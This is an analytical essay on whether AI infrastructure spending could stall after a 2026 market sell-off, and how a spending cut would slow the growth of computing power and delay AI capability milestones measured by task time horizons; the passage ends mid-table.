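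Budgets to 2027 show the size of this first jump but not the odds of another. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a further 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50% represents the greatest possible uncertainty. For later years, they derive a chance of about 4% a year from share prices in May 2026.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Yearly spending afterwards | Compared with the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 |
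|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 60% lower |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 9% higher |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | nearly three times as high |

In the top row, the companies were right about AI, which made them 2.7 times as productive. Spending still falls by 60% because they have finished building the machines that the jump justified and now only replace them. Even with another jump of the same size, spending settles at about its 2027 level. On these assumptions, spending keeps growing only if AI keeps producing large positive surprises.

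Spending reaches $441 billion less smoothly than the table suggests. In the simplest version of the model, where companies adjust immediately, they spend $1,715 billion in 2028 to prepare for a possible jump and $741 billion in 2029 if it doesn't come. By 2030, the chance of a jump has dropped to 4% and companies own far more machines than they want. The paper's figures for the capital stock imply negative spending that year, which would require the industry as a whole to sell off used chips. For their main charts, Wachter and Wachter assume companies close only a third of the gap between actual and desired machines each year, so spending falls more gradually.

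If managers have overestimated the first jump, Wachter and Wachter expect losses, falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcies. They don't put numbers on this case, but their formula allows a rough estimate. If AI has really made the companies only 1.5 times as productive, they would want machines worth $930 billion but own $1,669 billion. With a quarter wearing out each year, they could buy nothing for two years and still have enough. After that they would spend about $230 billion a year, less than they spent in 2025.

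The 2.7 figure is uncertain. Some of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and offices, and removing it would make the required jump larger. But companies competing to win the whole market can overspend without expecting such a large jump. Wachter and Wachter also assume that financing adjusts without friction. The companies in their model cut back because they no longer want the machines, whereas many real companies would have to cut back earlier because they couldn't raise the money.

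### Who has to stop first

| | Who covers the gap | What can force a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies with other profits | their older businesses, then bonds and new shares | pressure from shareholders, usually over several quarters |
| Developers that depend on new funding | new investors | a funding round that fails |
| Firms that borrow to rent out chips | lenders, and suppliers' guarantees | a loan they can't renew or a project they can't borrow for |

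The cloud companies have the most options for covering a funding gap. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports that in one week in late October, when AI shares were already falling, Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity. Ma quotes the market analyst Ed Yardeni, who expects these companies to keep their access to finance and continue spending.

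The companies are not equally safe. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company separately, as if it were building only for itself and expected to be the sole survivor. Amazon's spending then requires a 2-fold jump in productivity, Alphabet's a 3.1-fold jump and Oracle's a 6.1-fold jump. Oracle's estimated capex for 2027 is $105 billion, up from $7 billion in 2024, so it has bet far more relative to its old size than Amazon has.

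Developers such as OpenAI regularly have to persuade new investors. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including share awards. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If a developer runs out of money, the cloud companies suffer too. Wachter and Wachter base their $285 billion estimate for Amazon's 2027 capex partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to use, so some of Amazon's spending depends on those developers' ability to raise money.

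The firms that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, often called neoclouds, are the most exposed to a funding gap. A neocloud such as CoreWeave has no income from a search engine or online shop to cover its interest, and its chips lose value while it still owes money on them. But four neoclouds plus xAI spent only about $38 billion on capex in 2025, a tenth of what the five large companies spent. If they all stopped, the combined total would fall by only about 9%. They matter more as an early warning, because lenders will probably refuse them first.

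### When the supplier provides the money

Chip suppliers can keep weak customers in business for longer by helping to finance them. Suppose a developer wants to lease a data centre, but the landlord's bank doubts that the developer can pay the rent for ten years. A chipmaker promises to pay the rent if the developer can't. The bank now relies on the chipmaker's credit and lends to the landlord at a lower rate, the developer gets its data centre, and the chipmaker sells the chips for it.

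Nvidia does this on a large scale. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, and its stakes in private companies have risen to $47.9 billion, according to a note from the Indian broker JM Financial reported by NDTV Profit (2026). Investing News Network (2026) reports that Nvidia also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Broadcom has similarly promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of chip loans for Anthropic.

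These promises delay the third step of the chain, but they also move the risk to the companies at the end of it. A chipmaker has to pay when its customer fails, probably at a time when other customers are also buying fewer chips. Nvidia could probably cope, because its revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, more than the entire guarantee, and the rent falls due over many years. It is more likely that Nvidia would stop offering such support. JM Financial's analysts see a parallel with the telecom bust of 1999 to 2001 and expect trouble if outside investors stop funding the weaker customers.

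### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The sell-off that began in October 2026 is the first serious test of this chain. *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the Nasdaq-100's fall, JM Financial's note covers the other indices, and CNA (2026) reports CoreWeave's bond yield and Anthropic's lowest price.

| | Late November 2026 | Compared with |
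|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 17% lower | record in early October |
| American chip index | 40% lower | 2026 peak, in June |
| South Korea's Kospi | 48.5% lower | 2026 peak |
| S&P 500 | 8% lower | 2026 peak |
| Yield on CoreWeave's bonds due 2031 | almost 18% | 5% on ten-year US government bonds |
| Anthropic's shares | low of $73.85 | $83 offer price, $111.50 first trade |
| OpenAI's funding round | up to $20 billion at a value of $1.25 trillion | $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, sought in September |

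Investors have clearly become more pessimistic, mainly about future profits. Nvidia's revenue had just doubled, and analysts were still raising their profit forecasts for the chipmaker TSMC. Yet Nvidia's shares cost only about 13 times its expected yearly profit, the lowest multiple in five years. A buyer at that price earns 7.7% a year even if profits never grow again, so the price suggests that investors expect profits to fall. Good news didn't lift server makers' shares either. HPE's shares dropped 16.3% after it raised its revenue forecast, and an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* said that good results no longer lift sentiment.

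Capital has become more expensive too. CNA reports that the price of insurance against default reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Alphabet's record may still be a low price, because few people had worried that it would default.

CoreWeave's 18% is a high interest rate. Someone who lends CoreWeave $100 for a year at that rate gets $118 if the company survives and perhaps $40 if it fails, while a government bond returns $105 for certain. The loan and the bond have the same average return if the chance of default is about one in six. Lenders also want a reward for taking the risk, so they probably consider default somewhat less likely than that.

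CoreWeave said in November that it wouldn't sell regular bonds at these prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. On 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta, according to Investing News Network, which expects the loan to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt. Lenders are in effect relying on Meta to pay, so CoreWeave can still build what a strong customer has ordered, but it will struggle to build anything that doesn't yet have a customer.

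Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its listing before the worst of the fall, and it keeps that money whatever happens to its share price. The offer valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion originally expected. Reports from 1 December differ on what happened next. Exame puts its value at about $1.4 trillion, while Investing News Network reports that the shares are up around 14% but doesn't give a starting date.

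OpenAI had a harder time raising money. By the start of November it had secured about $11 billion and some investors had reduced their contributions, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round was still open a month later. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients, doubts about OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments, and warnings that the valuation may have to fall again. The full $20 billion would cover about five and a half months of operating losses, excluding share awards, at the latest rate. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in the year, so it probably won't run out of money soon, but investors are now offering less than it wanted, at a lower valuation.

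The chain had partly reached its third step by early December. Weak borrowers were losing some kinds of funding, but the large suppliers were still reporting record sales. Those sales come from orders customers placed months earlier, so they would be among the last figures to fall.

### Returns, votes, interest rates and tariffs

The sell-off had several causes, which would affect spending differently. Doubts about returns caused most of the losses in October. In mid-October, CoreWeave's rising bond yields set off a global fall in AI shares. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported even more negative cash flow and kept its spending plans.

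Voters then backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterm elections, by JM Financial's count. Two days after the vote, the American chip index fell by as much as 11.2%, according to The Korea Times, and the S&P 500 by 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The share price falls that day suggest that investors were more worried about construction than about returns. The chipmakers Micron and AMD fell about 14%, while Meta fell only 3.4% and Microsoft 2.8% (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). If a town blocks a data centre, the chipmaker may lose a sale, while Meta keeps its money or builds somewhere else. Meta's president said that every large cloud company was now considering building outside the United States. If they do, many of the chip orders will arrive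 later rather than disappear. The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive, since shares had risen the day after the election, when everybody already knew the result.

Interest rates have been rising, partly because of AI. Inflation was 3.8% in October, the Federal Reserve had raised rates for the first time since 2023, and investors thought it might do so again on 10 December. The consultancy Oxford Economics, which Ma also cites, argues that demand for chips and other equipment is keeping inflation up and that a slower build-out would ease it. Interest rates also rise during the boom in Caballero's model, because everybody wants to invest at once. If AI spending does push rates up, cutting it would bring them down a little and make the next round of spending cheaper to finance. This effect would dampen a downturn, while most other links in the chain would make it worse.

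Tariffs seem to have mattered least. The Trump administration proposed new ones on 14 trading partners on 25 November, the day the inflation figure came out. The Nasdaq-100 fell sharply that morning but recovered most of the loss before the close, and the sell-off had begun seven weeks earlier. The resignation and quick reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive also moved prices in November, but had little to do with whether AI is profitable.

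Most of the drop in AI shares probably reflects worries about AI itself, partly about returns and partly about permission to build. Tariffs and interest rates affect the whole market, yet the S&P 500 fell by only 8% while chip shares fell by 40%. However, rising rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies more, and chip shares had started falling before October.

By the earlier test, only the doubts about returns would produce an investment stall, but the causes can combine. An investment expected to earn 12% looks worthwhile when the cost of capital is 8%. If that cost rises to 10% and a permit arrives a year late, the investment may no longer be worth making, even though demand for AI hasn't changed.

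### Did anyone cut?

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon kept their spending plans in late October, and Microsoft said its spending would accelerate, although several large technology companies gave figures or forecasts below what analysts had expected. At the end of November, JM Financial's note still put spending by the four largest American cloud companies at about $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027, a rise of 28%.

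Other estimates for 2027 are similar. Wachter and Wachter's June figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to $985 billion. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Oreskovic, expects the industry to pass $1 trillion easily. He now thinks growth will peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, and that restrictions will stop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States.

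A 28% rise would be a sharp slowdown, though far from a fall in spending. According to Wachter and Wachter, capex at the five largest companies grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and was on course to grow by 98% in 2026. Ma cites a projection of nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Taken literally, the projection implies that spending will rise in 2027 and then stay flat for three years, but the $1 trillion may just be a rounded average.

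Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI's computing needs on the forum LessWrong, described a mild version of this in 2025. He thought a "crash" might only mean that revenue stopped tripling every year. Developers would keep their customers and keep using their existing training systems, which he expected to cost $22 billion to $35 billion each. But they would not build the next generation, due in 2027 and 2028, at the $150 billion scale they might otherwise have aimed for.

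Slower revenue growth could plausibly leave OpenAI short of the money it needs. Nesov guessed that OpenAI's revenue might level off at around $25 billion a year, in which case a $150 billion system would cost six years of revenue. If revenue tripled twice more, to $225 billion, the same system would cost eight months of revenue. His guess was too low, since OpenAI's annualised revenue has already reached about $50 billion, but whether it can afford such a system still depends on growth. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. If revenue only doubles, to $70 billion, it will be higher than ever but still $35 billion short of the plan, a gap larger than the amount OpenAI tried to raise in September.

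The next evidence comes in late January 2027, when the four large cloud companies report results and give their first spending guidance for the year. A combined total of around $935 billion would confirm the slowdown analysts already expect. A total close to $730 billion would mean no growth, and anything lower would be the first fall since 2023, when the five largest companies together spent 3% less than the year before. The companies' explanations will matter as much as the totals, because a company that blames permits or late deliveries still wants the machines, while one that says it is waiting for demand has started an investment stall.

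The total will be approximate, because Microsoft gives no annual capex guidance in its official filings and its financial year ends in June. A cut can also begin without showing up in guidance. When a cloud company rents computing power from a neocloud, it usually records the rent as an operating expense rather than capex, so it could stop signing such contracts without changing its capex guidance. As of March 2026, Microsoft also had $196.6 billion of signed leases that hadn't started yet, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier, with start dates as late as 2031. If it signs fewer from now on, the cut will first affect the builders who were counting on Microsoft, and may not show up in Microsoft's own spending until 2028 or later.

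## How a cut in spending reaches the supply of computing power

When companies do cut their budgets, the computing power in service can keep growing for years. Spending is a flow and the compute stock is what has accumulated, so a smaller flow still adds to the stock:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + spending on new chips × performance per dollar

Performance per dollar is the computing power that a dollar buys. Chips keep improving, so the same budget buys more computing power each year.

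Suppose chip spending has doubled every year, performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, and chips last five years. The computing power bought each year then grows 2.8-fold, and so does the total stock. An industry that buys 100 units this year bought 36 last year and 13 the year before, and its stock is about 155. If it spends the same amount next year, it buys 140 units and retires the 2 it bought five years earlier, which leaves it with 293.

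| Chip spending from now on | Stock now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 155 | 433 (2.8×) | 1,213 (2.8×) | 3,395 (2.8×) |
| Stays flat | 155 | 293 (1.9×) | 484 (1.7×) | 746 (1.5×) |
| Halves and stays there | 155 | 223 (1.4×) | 316 (1.4×) | 441 (1.4×) |

The stock nearly triples in three years even though spending has halved. It would shrink in the first year only if the industry cut spending by about 99%, because so few chips are old enough to retire. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals.

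But the industry also takes three years to reach a stock of computing power that it would have reached in one if the boom had continued. By then it has 13% of the computing power it would have had on trend, compared with 22% if spending had stayed flat. When spending is halved, annual growth dips to 1.3-fold in the fifth year, as the large amount of hardware bought at the end of the boom is retired at once.

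### Checking the assumptions

Spending has doubled each year on average, but not steadily. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's study of chip prices add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending tripled and then grew by 63%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that hardware costs for the largest machines grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Capital spending at the big technology companies is on course to nearly double in 2026, though some of that money is paying for more expensive memory.

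The takeoff essay's assumption that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year looks slightly low. Epoch AI estimates an improvement of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, though its *What you need to know about AI chips* gives about 30% a year over a longer period. Part of the past improvement came from doing calculations with less precise numbers, which have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little room to reduce them further.

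The performance a dollar buys also improves unevenly. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024. A one-year spending freeze would reduce the supply of computing power more if it coincided with a new generation of chips, because each unspent dollar would have bought more performance.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which depends on both spending and chip performance, has been growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The first signs of an investment stall would be similarly hard to distinguish from noise or a lull between chip generations in sales data.

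The example barely changes if the stock's trend growth is 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. With flat spending, the stock grows 1.9-, 1.7- and 1.6-fold in the next three years, and with halved spending it still grows about 1.4-fold a year. The shortfall is smaller because the trend is slower, and after three years of flat spending the stock is at about a third of its trend level.

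### If chips wear out sooner

Chip lifetimes matter more when spending falls than when it booms. The table shows how much the stock grows each year after spending halves, with the other original assumptions unchanged.

| Life of the chips | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.44× | 1.42× | 1.39× |
| 3 years | 1.39× | 1.30× | 1.14× |
| 2 years | 1.25× | 0.99× | 1.40× |

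If chips last only two years, the stock stops growing in the second year because the industry's largest purchases are already wearing out.

Some critics do think chips last about that long. The investor Michael Burry accuses technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which he estimates will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). He puts the realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to SpaceDaily. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), gives one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect who thinks heat and electrical stress destroy heavily used chips.

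Evidence from chips in service suggests longer lives. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full capacity, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Both companies have an interest in claiming long lifetimes, but A100s are still easy to rent. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study with an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, 62% of chips would still work after five years without repairs. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), five years is becoming the norm among cloud companies that specialise in AI, so the original assumption seems reasonable.

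Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that the owner of a working chip has no reason to run it if electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. Rents could fall by about 90% before the electricity bill alone exceeded them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its computing power grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. That works out at roughly $2 an hour per H100. A chip that draws 1,000 watts costs 20 cents an hour to run if the rest of the data centre uses another 1,000 watts per chip and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

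A spending cut might even lengthen chips' lives. Leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a five-year-old chip needs roughly five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Owners have a good reason to replace old chips early when power is scarce, but that reason weakens if they are buying fewer new ones. Old chips can also do serious research. Epoch AI found that the last model trained on a modern chip to rank among the ten largest of its time was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release.

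### Waiting for buildings and power

The industry owns many chips that it hasn't put into service yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, assuming chips take three to six months to go into service. Even if nobody had bought another chip, the computing power in service could still have grown by 25% to 67% over the following months.

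Buildings take longer. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, although Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion including the computers. A company that loses confidence halfway through construction has a strong reason to finish, since it can't recover most of what it has spent.

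Chips are the largest cost of a data center, and they go in near the end, so a company that cuts spending can finish construction and postpone the chips unless it has already signed contracts for them. A two-year construction time therefore doesn't guarantee two years of growth in computing power.

Scarce power also makes a moderate spending cut less harmful. Suppose a company wants to install 100 chips but has electricity for only 80. If it cuts its order to 80, it loses no working computing power, because the other 20 would have sat in a warehouse. The power used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly constant, so a company that stops increasing its chip budget needs the same amount of new power every year, while one that keeps doubling its budget needs twice as much new power with each doubling.

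### Has past spending already fixed the growth?

A reader commenting on Todd's essay about a possible crash in AI shares argued that a burst bubble would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. AI progress, the reader said, depends on exponential growth in compute and better algorithms, which depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would break those trends and slow progress. By contrast, the reader said, Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it, so having more or less money would hardly have affected the quality of the iPhone.

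Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but replied that much of the growth in computing power is "baked in" by past spending. If companies cut capital spending now, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and by then further advances might have attracted new investment. This persuaded the reader that lower investment and weaker capabilities were less likely than they had thought to reinforce each other enough to slow AI significantly.

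The reader may have given in too quickly. In the example, flat spending reduces the stock's growth in the first year from 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold. That year adds as much computing power as the boom would have added in about seven and a half months, or in about four months if spending halves. Todd is right that the stock keeps growing, but the reader's argument was about the exponential trend, which breaks as soon as fewer chips arrive. Installation delays postpone the break by three to six months, and orders that companies can't cancel might postpone it further. Two years of normal growth would require companies to keep taking larger deliveries throughout the downturn.

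Todd also argued that share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the cloud companies' revenue doesn't depend heavily on the economic cycle. He later added that this seemed less plausible than when he wrote the essay. Since then, capex has grown much larger relative to revenue, and lenders seem to be paying for much more of the computing power.

The caveat also weakens his point about past investment. A company with plenty of cash can choose to finish a half-built data centre, but a builder that needs a new loan for each stage may be unable to. Even the five largest companies together now spend more than their operations bring in.

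### Slowing down without a crash

Edelman and Ho argue in Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times that growth in computing power could also slow while investors remain confident. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase would therefore cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would pay off. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

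Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time and wait for results after each step. The waits get longer because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
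| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate from this table that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When they wrote, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect the cluster around 2035.

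A calculation reproduces the five-year delay. If a tenfold increase adds a year, a 2.2-fold increase adds about four months. The first 2.2-fold step then takes about 14 months instead of a year, and the fifth takes two and a half years. Reaching a trillion dollars takes just over five steps, or ten years. By the end, OpenAI's compute would be growing by less than 40% a year, even though nobody had lost faith in AI and OpenAI had never cut its spending. This slowdown would not be an investment stall, because it doesn't require returns to be disappointing.

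Edelman and Ho are unsure how large the effect is. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before it goes on sale. Developers can start applying for permits before they have the money, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though such a project would typically take one to two years. Governments could force projects to move faster, or robots could speed up construction. They also say that lead times might rise by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although their main estimate is a year. At 4 months, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2032 by the same calculation.

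Spending in 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, compared with the 2.2-fold trend. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Edelman and Ho gave Meta's Hyperion as an example of a long project, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

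One likely reason is that companies don't finish one step before starting the next. A company can begin a larger data centre every year even if each takes two years to build, and meanwhile it learns what customers will pay from the models it already sells. So longer lead times needn't slow growth, but companies have to commit money based on older information, which is Amodei's forecasting problem. Investors who have just lost money on AI shares may insist that companies wait for results before starting the next step. Edelman and Ho could still be right later, since the longest delays in their table begin when developers need new chip factories.

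### Who gets the existing machines

Even when the world's stock of computing power grows slowly, a developer can get more by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in service at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% of the stock in the original example and spending stays flat. To keep their own compute growing 2.8-fold a year, they would need 30% of the stock after one year, 50% after two and 91% after three. Reallocation could therefore sustain the leading developers' growth through a spending freeze for a year or two, but not for much longer.

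Anthropic has already done this on a smaller scale by renting all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The rest of the world's chips may be harder to get. Customers have reserved many of them under long contracts, and Meta and Google earn a lot of money by using large numbers of them to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show.

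If demand for AI weakens, renting computing power should become cheaper. A developer with a fixed budget gets 43% more computing power when rents fall by 30%. Chip buyers might benefit too, since Nvidia has high profit margins and could lower its prices. But a developer that has signed a ten-year contract at a fixed price gains nothing from lower rents. Lower rents also leave the owners of the machines with less money and less reason to buy new ones.

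Developers can also move machines from serving customers to research. Suppose a developer has 100 machines and uses half for each. If demand falls by 30%, it has 15 spare machines, and giving them to its researchers raises research compute by 30%. But if demand continues and investors stop funding the developer, it needs revenue quickly and may move 15 machines from research to serving customers, which cuts research compute by 30%. So an investment stall caused purely by a funding crisis could hurt research more than one caused by weak demand.

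Newer chips make it easier to free machines for research. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends as much on moving data quickly as on raw calculation. A developer can therefore serve the same customers with a smaller share of its computing power. Edelman and Ho thought in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their computing power, even if the total grew more slowly.

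### Factories that nobody builds

Cancelling a new chip factory reduces the supply of chips only years later. If chipmakers abandon plans for a factory in 2027, most of the lost production would have come from 2031 or 2032 onward. An upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, partly because the equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

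Suppose chipmakers had planned to expand capacity by 30% a year, and a downturn leads them to skip two years of expansion. Capacity ends up 41% below the old plan, and it stays that far below if they then resume growing by 30% a year. Cloud companies may have regained their confidence by then, but with chip production limited, they would bid up prices, so each dollar would buy less computing power. In the stock equation, the stall first reduces spending, then reduces performance per dollar several years later, when spending may already be back to normal.

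A single cautious supplier can cause such a shortage. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-speed memory those chips need. This memory was probably the tightest limit on production in late 2025. If TSMC keeps expanding but the memory makers stop expanding, the industry can build only as many complete chips as it has memory for. So even if new advances bring investors back within a couple of years, as Todd hopes, their money may buy less computing power than he expects.

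## How many years a compute slowdown costs

If a spending cut slows the growth of computing power from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the length of the delay to AI depends on how strongly progress relies on compute. Whitfill and colleagues offer the most direct way to estimate that delay in years. They measure progress by time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete.

The research organisation METR estimates time horizons by timing skilled people on software tasks and giving the same tasks to AI systems. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds 80% of the time only on easier tasks. Between 2019 and 2025 the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year.

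### From compute to time horizons

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when researchers can run more experiments, and β measures how much harder improvements are to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

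Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so algorithms there would improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If OpenAI stopped increasing its experimental compute, its algorithmic progress would gradually fade.

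Suppose training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly steady rates from 2018 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, which means that 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. Therefore

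growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454 for γ, horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so halving 2.8-fold yearly growth gives 1.67-fold growth, not 1.4-fold.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, log horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they used METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

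Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. The shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest one with little data for its size. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, R² rose to 0.949.

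The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only half of the model, because each family uses the same algorithms at every size. The chart therefore can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, the assumption behind almost half of the growth in effective compute. Historical data don't settle this question either, because compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew quickly over the same years.

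### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute grows at its projected 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028.

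| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | about 7 years |

The delays differ because the slowdown is permanent. If horizon growth halves at the end of Year 3 and never recovers, a milestone due at the end of Year 4 arrives a year late, because the last year of progress takes two. One due at the end of Year 10 arrives seven years late. Milestones that involve longer tasks or higher reliability require more progress after the slowdown begins, so they are delayed more.

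Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings of the horizon, or 14 months on the old trend. The forecast adds about two years, so horizons grow at roughly 40% of their old pace after the slowdown. This percentage is approximate because the published delays are rounded.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues try a version of their model in which extra compute lengthens the horizon by less and less as training runs get bigger. This version fits the 30 Llama and Qwen data points only slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but the compute slowdown then delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish in this way, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

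These delays do not require an investment stall, and a stall would add to them. Projected compute growth slows even if investors finance all of the enormous spending OpenAI planned.

### A rule for temporary stalls

An investment stall may end, in which case the delay is easier to calculate. Suppose compute normally grows n-fold a year, grows only s-fold a year during a stall of T years, and then returns to its normal growth rate without catching up. During the stall it grows by a factor of s^T, which would normally have taken T × log s / log n years. The delay is the rest of the stall:

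delay = T × (1 − log s / log n)

Compute that grows 1.4-fold a year increases 2.7-fold in three years. At 2.8-fold a year, the same increase takes about one year, so the three-year stall delays compute growth by about two years.

| Yearly growth of compute in the stall (normally 2.8-fold) | One-year stall | Three-year stall | Five-year stall |
|---|---|---|---|
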